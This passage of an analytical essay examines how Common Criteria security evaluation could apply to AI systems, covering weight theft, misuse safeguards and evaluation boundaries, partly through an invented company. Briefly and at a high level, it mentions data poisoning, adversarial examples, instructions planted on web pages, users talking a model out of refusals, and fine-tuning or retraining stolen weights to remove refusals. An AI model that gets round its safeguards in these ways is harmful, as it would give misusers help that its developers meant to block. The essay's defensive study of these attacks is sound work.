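# Applying Common Criteria security evaluation to AI systems and model weights

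## What a Common Criteria evaluation is and what it would examine in AI

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, gives the method that evaluators follow. A government office that buys a router cannot take it apart to check its security, so an independent laboratory examines the product against a written statement of its security claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. Patel (2026) notes in *SoK*, a study of how such evaluations fail, that in the United States these certificates control what agencies may buy for national security systems.

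Companies that build AI models also make security claims that outsiders cannot easily check. A developer may say that nobody can steal its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. It may also say that its safeguards prevent misuse. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Common Criteria offers three decades of practice in turning security claims into statements that outsiders can test. How much of that practice applies to AI depends on which of these claims a developer makes.

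### What the developer writes down

An evaluation starts from something of value, such as a server or the contents of a file. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022), which sets out the general model, calls this an asset. A threat is a harmful action on an asset by a hacker, a careless user or a computer process. Owners respond with controls. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as described, and correct if they do work as described. An evaluator judges sufficiency by analysing a document, and correctness mostly by testing and inspection.

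The developer defines the target of evaluation in a document called the security target. The target of evaluation is the part of a product or system being evaluated. It can be a whole product, a single co-processor on a chip, or a local network with all its terminals and servers. Everything outside it is the operational environment.

The developer then describes the security problem: the threats, any policies the product must enforce, and assumptions about the operational environment. For example, the developer might assume that the device is kept in a locked room or that its administrators have been trained. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true and do not test them, although they can object to one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The developer may not assume anything about the target itself, because the evaluation examines its behaviour. Evaluators also take the list of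 threats as given. The standard does not cover how the developer arrives at this list, although a note in Part 1 warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the list's quality.

The developer derives requirements from the problem. A security functional requirement states what the evaluated product must do. Developers take the wording from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard and fill in the blanks, so two vendors whose devices end idle sessions describe the feature in the same form. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven classes of functional requirements, including audit, cryptography and user authentication. A security assurance requirement states what evidence the developer must supply, and what checks the evaluators must make, before anyone relies on the claim that the product meets its functional requirements.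 This evidence includes a precise description of the product's interfaces and records of how the developer builds and stores the product.

A protection profile is a reusable statement of threats and requirements for a class of products. It helps buyers compare products such as routers, which would be hard if every vendor wrote its own list of requirements. ND iTC, an international group from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities, wrote the current profile for routers and switches, the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025).

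The standard has two ways to set how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. The older one is a scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, which Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines as ready-made packages of assurance requirements. Level 1 suits products that face no serious threats. At this level, evaluators test the product against its specification, read its guidance and search public sources for known weaknesses, all of which they can do without the developer's help. From level 4, the developer must give evaluators access to the implementation itself, such as source code. Level 7 requires a partly mathematical description of the design. As the levels rise, evaluators also search more deeply for vulnerabilities and consider attackers with more attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs.

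The level measures how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, so a product with few security functions can reach a high level. Sun and colleagues point out that a higher level indicates a more secure product only when the products being compared have the same necessary functions in their security targets.

Under the newer approach, exact conformance, the security target must include every requirement in a protection profile and add none, and evaluators carry out the test activities published with the profile. The American scheme has replaced assurance levels with this model. According to Patel, buyers can compare products within a category but can no longer ask for a deeper evaluation of one of them.

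### From claim to certificate: a router

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the American scheme, under which a product's developer contracts with an approved laboratory and pays its fee. In June 2026, NIAP finished validating a family of large routers and switches that run the Junos operating system. NIAP's validation report (2026) lists HPE Juniper Networking as the developer and sponsor of the evaluation, and Acumen Security of Rockville, Maryland, as the laboratory.

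In its security target, Juniper claimed conformance to an earlier version of the network device profile. It added a module for MACsec, which encrypts traffic on the link between neighbouring devices, and a package for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in remotely. These claims committed Juniper to a device that, among other things, authenticates every user before allowing any management action, keeps a log of security events, ends idle sessions, and lets an administrator check the digital signature on an update before installing it.

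Patel, who evaluated network and server products at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, gives the clearest account of what a laboratory does with such a list. Patel writes from one person's experience of one scheme and makes no claim about how often things go wrong. The evaluators begin with the security target and check that its boundary and conformance claims are consistent. Then they unbox the device and follow the vendor's manuals to set up the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which a certificate will apply. Sometimes the manuals leave out a step or name a menu that no longer exists, and the evaluator has to reset the device to factory settings.

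The evaluator compares the device with its documents, testing one requirement at a time. Suppose the security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are named combinations of encryption algorithms. The evaluator offers each one to the device, watches the network traffic, and might find that only nine work. To test whether the device rejects forged credentials, the evaluator builds a chain of digital certificates with a deliberate fault and checks that the device rejects it for the right reason. Most of the work is like this second test, in which the evaluator attempts something forbidden and checks that the device refuses it. If a claim proves false, the developer has to change the product or amend the security target.

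The vulnerability analysis follows the functional tests. In evaluations against a protection profile, this analysis is narrower than most buyers imagine. Evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses that might apply, then try to exploit what they find, acting as an attacker with little time and ordinary equipment.

The laboratory must record each verdict in enough detail for a sceptical reader to reconstruct the test, and it gathers the verdicts in an evaluation technical report. Acumen's report is dated 3 June 2026. NIAP's validators, who came from the MITRE Corporation, reviewed the individual steps, agreed with the laboratory's conclusions, and issued their own report on 25 June. NIAP publishes a list of products that pass. Buyers can read the security target and the validators' report, but the laboratory's technical report is not published.

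### What a certificate covers

A certification body that issues a certificate asserts only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, following the standard method, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page adds that a certificate must come with a certification report and the security target, since without them nobody can tell what the laboratory examined.

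The Juniper case shows how narrow this is. The findings cover only release 24.4R2 of the operating software on the listed models, not later releases. MACsec can run in a shared mode with several stations, but the evaluated configuration requires administrators to set it up separately on each point-to-point link, so the evaluation does not cover devices running in shared mode. NIAP and the Canadian scheme also disclaim any endorsement or warranty.

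A certificate also does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities. Patel recalls a certified device for entering bank card PINs that attackers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. No evaluator had thought of such a cheap attack, and because evaluators work by testing hypotheses about weaknesses, they cannot find one that nobody has hypothesised.

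Certificates also have a time limit. They stay on the international list for five years and then move to an archive, under a rule in force since June 2019, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page. Schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to a patched version, but by default it applies to a fixed version at a fixed date. According to Patel, certification commonly takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

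### Origins, recognition and the current editions

The standard goes back to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged three earlier sets of criteria, one American, one Canadian and one European, so that vendors would not need a separate evaluation for each market. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement now serves to spare vendors those repeat evaluations, and had 36 participating countries by August 2025. Some of these countries issue certificates, while the rest only accept them. China is not a member but has a national version of the standard.

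According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, the recognition arrangement covers evaluations against an internationally developed profile, which may use requirements up to level 4. It covers other evaluations only at levels 1 and 2. Deeper evaluations therefore count mainly in the country that performed them or under regional agreements.

The United Kingdom, a founding member, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still accepts those issued elsewhere. British vendors had shown little demand for certification, and the National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less important relative to system design, awareness of threats and quick response. That conclusion is relevant to AI systems because they change faster than most products and depend heavily on how their developers run them.

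The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. It brought exact conformance into the text of the standard and added a framework for writing test activities tailored to a technology. It also introduced a way for evaluators to examine one part of a product, such as a module that stores keys, more closely than the rest, and added rules for reusing results when a certified component goes into a larger product. These last two changes could matter for AI systems, which combine ordinary software and hardware with a learned model.

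The May 2026 editions make mostly minor changes. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new Part 1, lists revised terminology, corrected mistakes and more accurate rules for certain conformance claims. For Part 3, the catalogue of assurance requirements, ISO/IEC (2026) lists updated terms and the addition of one missing instruction to developers. Neither list of main changes mentions AI, which ISO is handling in separate projects. Practice also lags behind the published standard. Acumen evaluated the Juniper devices in 2026 under the 2017 version, and CCUF (2026), the forum of the standard's users, reported significant difficulties in moving existing profiles to the 2022 version.

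### A secret to keep and a behaviour to rely on

Model weights fit the standard's concept of an asset almost unchanged. Common Criteria addresses the unauthorised disclosure, modification and loss of use of assets, and theft of weights is unauthorised disclosure. One sample threat in Part 1 is a paid hacker with substantial expertise who remotely copies confidential files from a company network, a description that covers the theft of weight files. The new edition of Part 2, the catalogue of functional requirements (ISO/IEC, 2026), has matching families for access control, the flow of information, export out of the target and the confidentiality of stored data.

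A developer could claim, for example, that only the software that runs the model may read the decrypted weights. An evaluator could log in under every other kind of account, try to read the file, and check that the system refuses each time. Accounts and interfaces, like cipher suites, can be listed in full, so the evaluator can test them all. The claim would still apply after the developer trained a new model, because it concerns how the weights are protected, not what they contain.

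The resemblance is weaker for protections outside the container. Large developers keep weights in data centres where many people and machines handle them, and much of the protection comes from guards, staff vetting and procedures. The standard leaves out such administrative measures unless they relate directly to the product's security functions, and its evaluators do not examine the operational environment at all. Part 1 of Common Criteria gives the example of an objective that administrators do not behave maliciously. The customer can write penalties into the administrators' contracts, but the evaluation does not check whether they are honest. Most buyers of an office router can accept that assumption, but an employee with access to the weights is one of the likelier thieves, so here it would exclude an important threat from the evaluation.

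Safeguards against misuse are harder to fit into the Common Criteria. A person trying to misuse an AI model usually has a valid account and types a request into the ordinary interface. Authentication and access control can work correctly and no secret may leak, but the safeguard still has to assess what the user is asking for and what an answer would make possible. A wrong assessment may harm people who have no connection with the system, whereas the standard's general model starts with owners who protect what they value.

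The standard does not forbid claims about safeguards. Functional requirements describe properties that users can detect through inputs and outputs, and a refusal is an output. Evaluating a router also consists largely of provoking refusals. But the router's evaluator works from a list, and Patel argues that the precision of profile-based evaluation depends on having one. A learned component has no such list. Training produces its behaviour, its version changes whenever the weights do, and people discover its typical failures, such as inputs crafted to fool it, although a list would require specifying them in advance. Patel leaves open what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert. The argument rests on the structure of the standard, not on experience of evaluating AI, but it seems hard to avoid for a claim in the form "the model refuses", because there are endlessly many ways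 to ask for help with a weapon. An evaluator who tries a thousand of them and gets only refusals has good evidence about those requests and some evidence about similar ones, which is a weaker result than the one for the cipher suites.

A certificate would look the same in both cases. According to the standard's introduction, unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties "can result in meaningless evaluation results", and certification bodies should check for these problems before relying on the standard's flexibility.

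The claim about safeguards also depends on the claim about weight security. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its input classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing. A security target for safeguards would have to assume that the weights stay with the developer, and the evaluators would accept this assumption without testing it.

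## Proposals to evaluate AI under Common Criteria

The May 2026 editions of Common Criteria left AI to separate ISO projects. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and CLR Labs, a French testing company, have also begun their own work. As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have finished a text that a developer could cite in a security target. Much of the work is public only as short abstracts in the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), which met in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026. The abstracts describe the presenters' aims but very little of their methods.

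### ISO's notes for developers and evaluators

The working group responsible for Common Criteria, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, began studying AI in April 2024 and uses the study to develop more specific projects, according to its *Liaison Statement* (2026). The broadest of these is ISO/IEC 26160, which ISO describes as a set of application notes (explanations of how to apply existing text to a particular technology). Some notes will accompany the assurance requirements in Part 3 of Common Criteria, and others will accompany the work units, the individual tasks that ISO/IEC 18045 sets for evaluators.

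For example, the standard requires the developer to uniquely identify the evaluated version. For a router, that means linking a version number to a firmware image. A note for AI could specify whether the developer must also identify the weights, the training data and any standing instructions the model receives. This is a guess about the notes' contents, since the working group circulates its drafts to its own experts.

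The project's scope is less definite about what an AI product must do. It lists AI-specific functional requirements only as something to consider, in an "extended" class, meaning one outside the existing catalogue in Part 2. Such a class would matter more for safeguards than for weights, because the catalogue already has requirements for controlling access to a file.

The ballot on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, and the ISO/IEC project began on 3 February 2026. At its March meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) chose a German lead editor, Arnold Abromeit, and co-editors from the United States, South Korea and China. The group asked the editors for a first working draft by 12 June and its experts for comments by 31 July. At the same meeting, it allowed 17 months between first working draft and publication for the revision of an unrelated hardware standard. At that pace, ISO/IEC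 26160 would appear in late 2027, though a new standard may well take longer than a revision.

In a parallel study, the working group is examining whether the standard's concept of a target of evaluation, which was designed for products on the customer's own premises, suits cloud services and AI. The study may lead to a new definition. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2025) records that the group extended the study by six months in September 2025. The group extended it by another six months in March 2026.

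Notes from ISO alone would not give developers a protection profile to claim. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) lists nine technical communities that write specifications for products such as databases, printers and encrypted drives. None deals with AI, which the statement mentions only as a possible area for a new community.

### Two French proposals

ANSSI set up its working group in 2025 with French evaluation laboratories and other French organisations. *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (ICCC, 2026) describes the group's generic approaches, which are based on Common Criteria "with some extensions" and are not tied to a particular use or assurance level. The abstract does not specify the extensions. The speakers, one from ANSSI and one from the laboratory company Serma, were also due to explain how the group would seek international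 approval.

ANSSI's definition of AI security suggests their likely scope. The agency counts deliberate attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability as cybersecurity. It treats unreliable answers and hallucinations as safety issues when no attacker is involved, and deals with them only where they indirectly affect security. Under this definition, a user who tricks a model into giving forbidden help would presumably count as an attacker. Dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question would not be a security problem, although developers want their safeguards to prevent that too.

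CLR Labs has gone further towards something a developer could use. In its ICCC presentation, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), CLR Labs reports that it has developed a modular protection profile for machine learning systems in general. The profile takes its list of things to protect from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

A profile normally needs its own evaluation. The EU regulation on Common Criteria certification (on EUR-Lex) calls for evaluators to examine profiles separately from products and at least as strictly as security targets. The CLR Labs abstract mentions no such evaluation. CLR Labs also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it offers assessments under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *CLR launches comprehensive biometrics digital ID testing program*.

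### Positions of the national schemes

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security planned an evaluation scheme broader than Common Criteria. Loevenich (2022), in *Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications*, proposed a single set of criteria and a single methodology for all AI components. An assessor would start with a complete system, such as a vehicle, and identify its risks in use. The assessor would then turn those risks into requirements for each AI component, test the components, and combine the results into a judgement about the whole system. Developers could use the criteria for self-assessment, and outside bodies could use them for certification. The road map ran to 2025. Germany now contributes most visibly through the lead editor of ISO/IEC 26160.

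Italian officials have offered a general view more than a plan. In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), an officer of the Italian cybersecurity agency ACN argues that the roles and activities in certification should evolve but don't need to be replaced. Two other ACN officials announced a talk on a new way to evaluate and maintain products in the age of AI, but the programme gives only the talk's title.

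Japan has focused on how to rate attacks on learned models. Naruki Kai of IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, leads the ISO project on this, ISO/IEC 25959. The American scheme, run by NIAP, has no comparable public position. An American expert, Jade Stewart, leads ISO's general study of AI, and NIAP gave a general update on its scheme at the Rome conference. But NIAP requires exact conformance to a profile, so American laboratories could evaluate little for an AI developer until someone writes a suitable profile.

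*AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025) presents preliminary results of a feasibility study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to the study, the EU's Common Criteria scheme would need new functional and assurance components, as well as protection profiles, before it could cover AI-specific controls. Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that the study was not a certification scheme.

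### Attacking the model or testing around it

The Japanese and CLR Labs proposals disagree about what an evaluator should attack. Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, who presented the Japanese-led work in ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), says traditional security measures are often insufficient against attacks specific to AI. One such attack is the adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misclassifies it. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, the British Standards Institution's notice of the project, describes a patch on a stop sign that causes a car's vision system to classify the sign as a speed limit. Under this approach, an evaluator makes such patches, tests them on the model, and rates how much effort a successful attack took.

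CLR Labs proposes applying ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to assets that only AI systems have. Its presenters contrast this with the current state of the art, in which evaluators concentrate on exploiting the model itself. They argue that their method can be a solid basis for certifying an AI system.

The two approaches would test training data differently. In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts corrupted examples into a training set to teach the model a hidden fault. An evaluator following the KDDI approach would want to know how many corrupted examples the attack takes and whether the fault survives training. An evaluator following CLR Labs would presumably try to get write access to the developer's data store through a weak password or an exposed interface. If outsiders cannot write to the store, that evaluator has ruled out one route of attack but learned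 nothing about the model. A developer who collects training data from the open internet cannot prevent poisoning by securing the store, because anyone can publish corrupted examples online.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether an attacker has to break into anything. The person with the patch on the stop sign does not touch the car's computer, and a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal does not break in either, so penetration testing could miss both. The case for testing safeguards by attacking the model looks strong, and CLR Labs would have to explain how its method detects such failures.

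Weight theft mostly supports CLR Labs' position, because a thief who gets in through a faulty network device uses an ordinary attack, even though the asset is unusual. AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also treats this kind of theft as conventional. Its catalogue of attacks, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), includes model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to copy it, but leaves out theft of a model through a network flaw. The catalogue assumes that developers already defend against conventional attacks. An evaluator who studied only the attacks it lists would miss the most direct way to steal a weight file.

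A laboratory with enough time and money could use both methods. The dispute is over whether conventional testing is enough. The CLR Labs abstract announces a demonstration but reports no results, and Hidano mentions a trial on a model product only as a possible future project. ISO/IEC 25959 formally covers only image recognition, although it allows other uses and Hidano intends to discuss language models and agents. ENISA's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) had already left open how far certification should take account of AI risks alongside traditional ones.

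### The argument for evaluating AI this way

Whatever evaluators attack, the case for using Common Criteria on AI rests on four premises:

1. Developers' security claims about AI are now too loose for anyone to check.
2. Putting the claims into the standard's set documents would make them checkable.
3. Independent laboratories could check them.
4. The results would tell other people how far to rely on a system.

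If all four are true, developers have good reason to submit their AI security claims for evaluation.

The best reason to think current claims are too loose is that many of them are compatible with any test result. If a developer announces that its safeguards prevent misuse without naming a version, a configuration or the skill of the person attempting the misuse, a failed test need not contradict the announcement. Claims that mention a certificate can also be unclear. In March 2025 the firewall maker Clavister announced that its latest "AI-powered" software had been certified at level 4 with additions. Readers could easily have concluded that a laboratory had examined the AI, but Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target.

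One objection to this premise is that loose wording may reflect real ignorance. A developer that does not know under what conditions a learned safeguard fails may be unable to honestly make a more precise claim. The objection applies less to claims about weights, because those claims concern access to a file.

Clavister's correction is also good evidence for the value of standard documents, because readers could check the announcement against the security target, which settled what the certificate covered. But a precise document can describe the wrong thing. Patel reports that companies sometimes set the boundary on the advice of consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. Companies may also assign one security function after another to the operational environment. Each step can be reasonable, but together they leave little of substance to evaluate. An AI developer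 could do the same by placing the input classifier, or the model itself, outside the boundary.

Laboratories have adapted to unfamiliar technology before, which is the strongest reason to expect that they could check claims about AI. The smart card industry developed its own tables for rating attacks, and BSI's notice proposes the same for deep learning. But the notice also shows how much there is to learn. Evaluators searching for known weaknesses would face about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Counting titles is a crude measure, since many papers concern similar attacks or other kinds of model, but no laboratory could read them all in an evaluation meant to last a few months. The proposed table is supposed to help evaluators discard attacks that need more effort than the product claims to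 resist.

Patel notes that the depth of vulnerability analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, a laboratory that looks harder than its competitors may lose customers.

A certificate gives a buyer who cannot test a system a verdict from someone other than the seller, but the buyer may read too much into it. Patel points out that testing is most thorough where it is easiest, and the certificate does not show which requirements received less attention. Researchers also found ROCA, a serious cryptographic flaw, in chips that had passed evaluation for resistance to highly capable attackers.

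The US Defense Department's inspector general has also raised concerns about NIAP's evaluation and certification process. It issued a separate advisory on the process while auditing how the department handled vulnerabilities in two Ivanti network products (DoD OIG, 2025). Pascu lists a further difficulty with AI among the open challenges. Developers retrain their models, and some systems keep learning in use, so the system a buyer relies on may no longer be the one the laboratory tested.

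## Deciding which parts of an AI system are evaluated

A laboratory examines only what the developer has placed inside the target of evaluation. Deciding what to include is usually easy for a router in a metal case. An AI service consists of a weight file, the software that runs it, filters, account systems, data centres and staff, and the developer can include almost any combination of these. Two developers with identical systems could therefore obtain certificates that support very different claims.

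### How a function leaves the evaluation

A security target sets the boundary between the target of evaluation and its operational environment. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) requires the developer to describe the physical and logical scope of the target of evaluation, meaning its components and the functions they perform. The environment includes any part of the product outside the boundary, as well as the building around it. The 2026 edition keeps the sections on these concepts.

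After listing the threats, the developer writes security objectives, which are short statements of how to counter them, and assigns each one to the target or to the environment. The document must show that the objectives together counter every threat. Its conclusion holds if the target meets its requirements, which evaluators check, and the environment meets its objectives, which they assume.

If a product checks passwords itself, the evaluator enters wrong passwords and confirms that the product rejects them. Many products can also let a company's central user directory check passwords. If the developer writes the security target that way, it still lists impostors as a threat and includes an objective that counters them, but the evaluator no longer tests whether the directory rejects a wrong password.

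The standard lets a developer leave a component, such as a directory, out of the evaluation because checking everything takes time and money. Another evaluation may already have covered the component, or its supplier may be unable or unwilling to provide design documents. The developer then has to put the component in the operational environment and state, as an objective, that it works as intended.

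A developer can also narrow the evaluation by prescribing a particular configuration in the product's guidance. The Juniper evaluation left out MACsec's shared mode this way. If the guidance allows several configurations, each must meet all the requirements, so developers have a reason to allow few.

### Four boundaries for one company

Larkfield is an invented company that serves a language model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about two terabytes, which is too much for one AI chip, so Larkfield splits each copy across several chips. It runs many copies in a data centre rented from a cloud provider. Customers reach the model through a chat application or their own software. They can let it use tools such as a web browser, and businesses can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Larkfield's staff use an internal version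 without the customer version's filters. Thirty engineers have administrator accounts on the cluster.

Larkfield could limit the evaluation to the model itself, meaning the weight file and the program that turns inputs into outputs. An evaluator could use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that the file is the one named in the security target, and test how the model answers particular requests. Larkfield would have to provide access to the model, a description of the inputs it accepts, and records linking the file to a training run. The evaluation would give limited evidence about misuse, because nobody can list a model's learned behaviour in advance and a bare model has no accounts to suspend. It would not cover theft at all, because the storage is part of the environment.

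**The model with its safeguards.** A wider boundary includes the classifiers, the monitoring system and the account controls. Larkfield could now claim that every request passes through the input classifier, that a suspended account gets no answers, and that the service stops if the classifier crashes. It would have to give the evaluator the classifier's settings, test accounts of each type, and a design showing every route to the model. It would also have to provide a way to crash the classifier. Patel warns that tests of this kind may run on a specially modified build rather than the product that ships.

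This boundary would still exclude weight theft and the people who read the alerts. An evaluator could confirm that the monitoring system flags a suspicious account, but not that anyone at Larkfield acts on the flag.

**The storage and serving cluster.** Here the claims concern theft of the weights. Larkfield could claim that only the serving software can read the decrypted weights, that the cluster logs every attempt to copy them, and that no single administrator can export them. Evaluators would need an inventory of every machine that holds a copy of the weights, the network design, and an account of how Larkfield creates and stores its encryption keys.

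Some of that evidence belongs to other companies. For example, encryption keys depend on a physical source of randomness, and Patel points out that a tenant on a rented virtual machine may be unable to identify that source. Larkfield might have to leave the provider's equipment in the environment and trust it. This boundary would also exclude attacks in which a user talks the model into giving forbidden help, or a thief copies the model from the training cluster or a researcher's workstation.

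A boundary around **the whole organisation** would add those other copies, the internal version of the model and the staff. Larkfield could claim that it vets engineers before giving them access and closes their accounts on the day they leave. The evidence would be personnel records, written procedures, interviews and site visits. Attacks through the cloud provider or a chip supplier would still be outside the boundary.

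Common Criteria has no criteria for much of this, although its evaluators do inspect how and where a developer builds a product. The draft of the current Part 1, ISO/IEC (2024), leaves the rest to accreditation, a separate decision by an authority to let a product operate in its full surroundings, including people and premises. The result of a product evaluation is one input to that decision. According to the draft, other techniques suit the non-technical parts better.

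Larkfield could instead commission two evaluations, one of the safeguards and one of the cluster. The security target for the safeguards would assume that the weights stay on the cluster, and the cluster's certificate would give some support to that assumption. The standard allows such pairs and gives the example of an operating system that relies on a separately evaluated firewall. But it treats the two evaluations as unrelated, so the buyer would have to check that they are compatible. If both assume that administrators are honest, neither evaluation covers attacks by a dishonest administrator.

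### Accurate certificates that mislead

Suppose Larkfield has the cluster evaluated on the assumption that its administrators are honest. The cluster passes every test, and Larkfield truthfully announces that an independent laboratory has examined how it protects its weights from theft. Any of the thirty engineers might still be able to copy the file, and this would not contradict the certificate.

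Security targets typically assume that administrators follow the rules, but some trust them more than others, according to a note in ISO/IEC's draft. One of the sample threats in Common Criteria is a system administrator who violates users' privacy. Larkfield could instead have listed a dishonest administrator as a threat and made the cluster responsible for countering it. The cluster would then need a function to do so, such as requiring two engineers to approve any export. An evaluator could test this by logging in as one engineer and trying to export the weights without a second approval.

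Excluding tools is another way to narrow the evaluation. Larkfield's guidance might require tools to be off in the evaluated configuration, so that the model receives only what the user types. Many customers would want the model to have a browser, but turning it on would take them outside that configuration and expose the model to web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. Patel describes a similar gap between certified settings and actual use in ordinary products. Vendors put the certified settings in a special supplement, while administrators work from the normal manuals, and some run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

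When a customer fine-tunes the model, this produces new weights, which the original certificate does not cover. A customer may be able to train the model until it stops refusing. If the security target leaves out the fine-tuning interface, the evaluators have no reason to test how Larkfield screens the training examples that customers upload.

An employee can ask the internal version of an AI system for help that the public service would refuse, and so can a hacker who takes over the employee's account. The internal version is still the easiest part to leave out of the evaluation, because no customer uses it.

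Under the standard's general model, nobody should present the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. This rule restricts what developers may say about a certificate, but not where they draw the boundary of the evaluation. Readers can easily conclude from a true statement that a certificate covers more than it does, as Clavister's announcement about its "AI-powered" firewall showed.

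Some narrow boundaries are still reasonable. Closely examining the module that holds the encryption keys may reduce the risk of theft more than shallowly examining the whole cluster. A developer with no evidence about a component is also right to leave it out. A narrow evaluation becomes a problem when the developer uses it to support a broad public claim. A buyer can check for this by listing everything that must work properly for the claim to be true, then looking up each item in the security target. For the claim that nobody can steal the weights, the list includes the thirty administrators.

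### Patel's study of evaluation failures

Patel's study describes how such boundaries come about in practice. It draws on the standard, American protection profiles, published security targets and certification reports, earlier research, and Patel's own work as an evaluator. Patel included a class of failure only if it recurred across vendors, arose in an identifiable evaluation task, and was something a product team could have prevented. The study lists nine classes, in roughly the order they come up in an evaluation.

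| Class of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope of the security target | The boundary leaves out the parts that customers rely on |
| Conformance to a profile | The profile requires local storage for logs, and the device has none |
| Coverage of requirements | The device accepts an old protocol that it claims to reject |
| Assurance evidence | The developer cannot link a version number to the software under test |
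| Cryptography | An algorithm's validation certificate applies to a different processor |
| Functional testing | Evaluators test a device less thoroughly when it has to start the connection |
| Vulnerability analysis | Evaluators miss known flaws in a software library that nobody told them about |
| Guidance | A required setting disappears when the device restarts |
| Change after certification | An administrator installs a security patch and leaves the certified version |

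Patel attributes seven of the classes to decisions or habits that product teams can change. The other two, vulnerability analysis and change after certification, come from the evaluation model itself. Better preparation only reduces them, so they do not fit Patel's third test for inclusion very well.

An evaluation boundary can be too wide or too narrow. If a developer includes a third-party library without access to its design documents, the evaluation stalls because the developer cannot supply the required evidence. If the boundary is too narrow, the evaluation may run smoothly but produce a certificate of little value. Moving the boundary late is expensive because the developer has to reissue the security target and the laboratory has to rework its test plans.

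Patel advises developers to name, before signing a contract, who will supply design evidence and test access for every component inside the evaluation boundary. If a developer can't name anyone for a component, it should get a written commitment or move the boundary to exclude that component. This would keep Larkfield from promising evidence about the cloud provider's firmware, but it would also let Larkfield justify excluding the firmware even if a thief could exploit it. The advice is therefore better at preventing stalled evaluations than at preventing ones that leave out components important to security.

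There is little public evidence on boundaries. Patel cites the revision histories of two security targets. One, from the Canadian scheme, records that the developer expanded the boundary in response to the certifier. The other, for Red Hat's JBoss software, shows requirements removed in one revision and components added in a later one. Both show that the boundary changed during evaluation, but neither shows that a finished certificate covered too little. The Canadian case suggests that certifiers sometimes object to a narrow boundary.

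The rest depends on earlier research, practitioners' reports and Patel's experience at one laboratory. Readers cannot check Patel's firsthand account because of client confidentiality. Patel worked mainly on cryptographic testing, evidence and guidance. The study examines no AI product, so it can only suggest that AI evaluations would have the same boundary problems.

### Letting a profile draw the line

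Developers may choose boundaries that suit them, but others could set the boundaries instead by writing a protection profile, which can specify the threats that the target must counter itself. Under what Common Criteria calls strict conformance, a developer may add threats and requirements to those in the profile, but may add an assumption only if it does not relieve the target of anything the profile requires it to do. Suppose a profile for model-serving clusters required the cluster itself to stop a lone administrator from exporting weights. Larkfield could not avoid that requirement by assuming that its administrators are honest.

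The American scheme has also limited how far vendors can narrow the scope of an evaluation. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, a commentary by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that since February 2025 an evaluation has had to include a product's "core functionality", defined as the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it. atsec reads the policy as requiring vendors to claim every applicable profile and module. For example, NIAP might ask why a product with wireless networking does not claim the module for wireless clients.

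A protection profile works well against a single developer quietly leaving out an awkward component, but less well when the profile has the same omission. If the profile assumes honest administrators, every certificate issued under it inherits that assumption. The American scheme's exact conformance rule makes this worse in one respect, because a more careful developer cannot add the insider threat to its own security target unless the profile provides for it.

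The marketing test would also leave out much of what matters at Larkfield. It might well include tool use and fine-tuning, because the company sells answers to customers' requests. But it would leave out the internal version, which Larkfield does not market, and the storage of the weights, which is rarely why customers buy the service.

A profile seems more promising for weight storage than for safeguards. Clusters at different companies hold the same kind of asset and face similar thieves, so one profile could plausibly set requirements for all of them. The functions of AI products change more often. For example, a profile written for chatbots before they could browse the web would probably not have listed web pages as a source of attacks.

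### When the customer never holds the product

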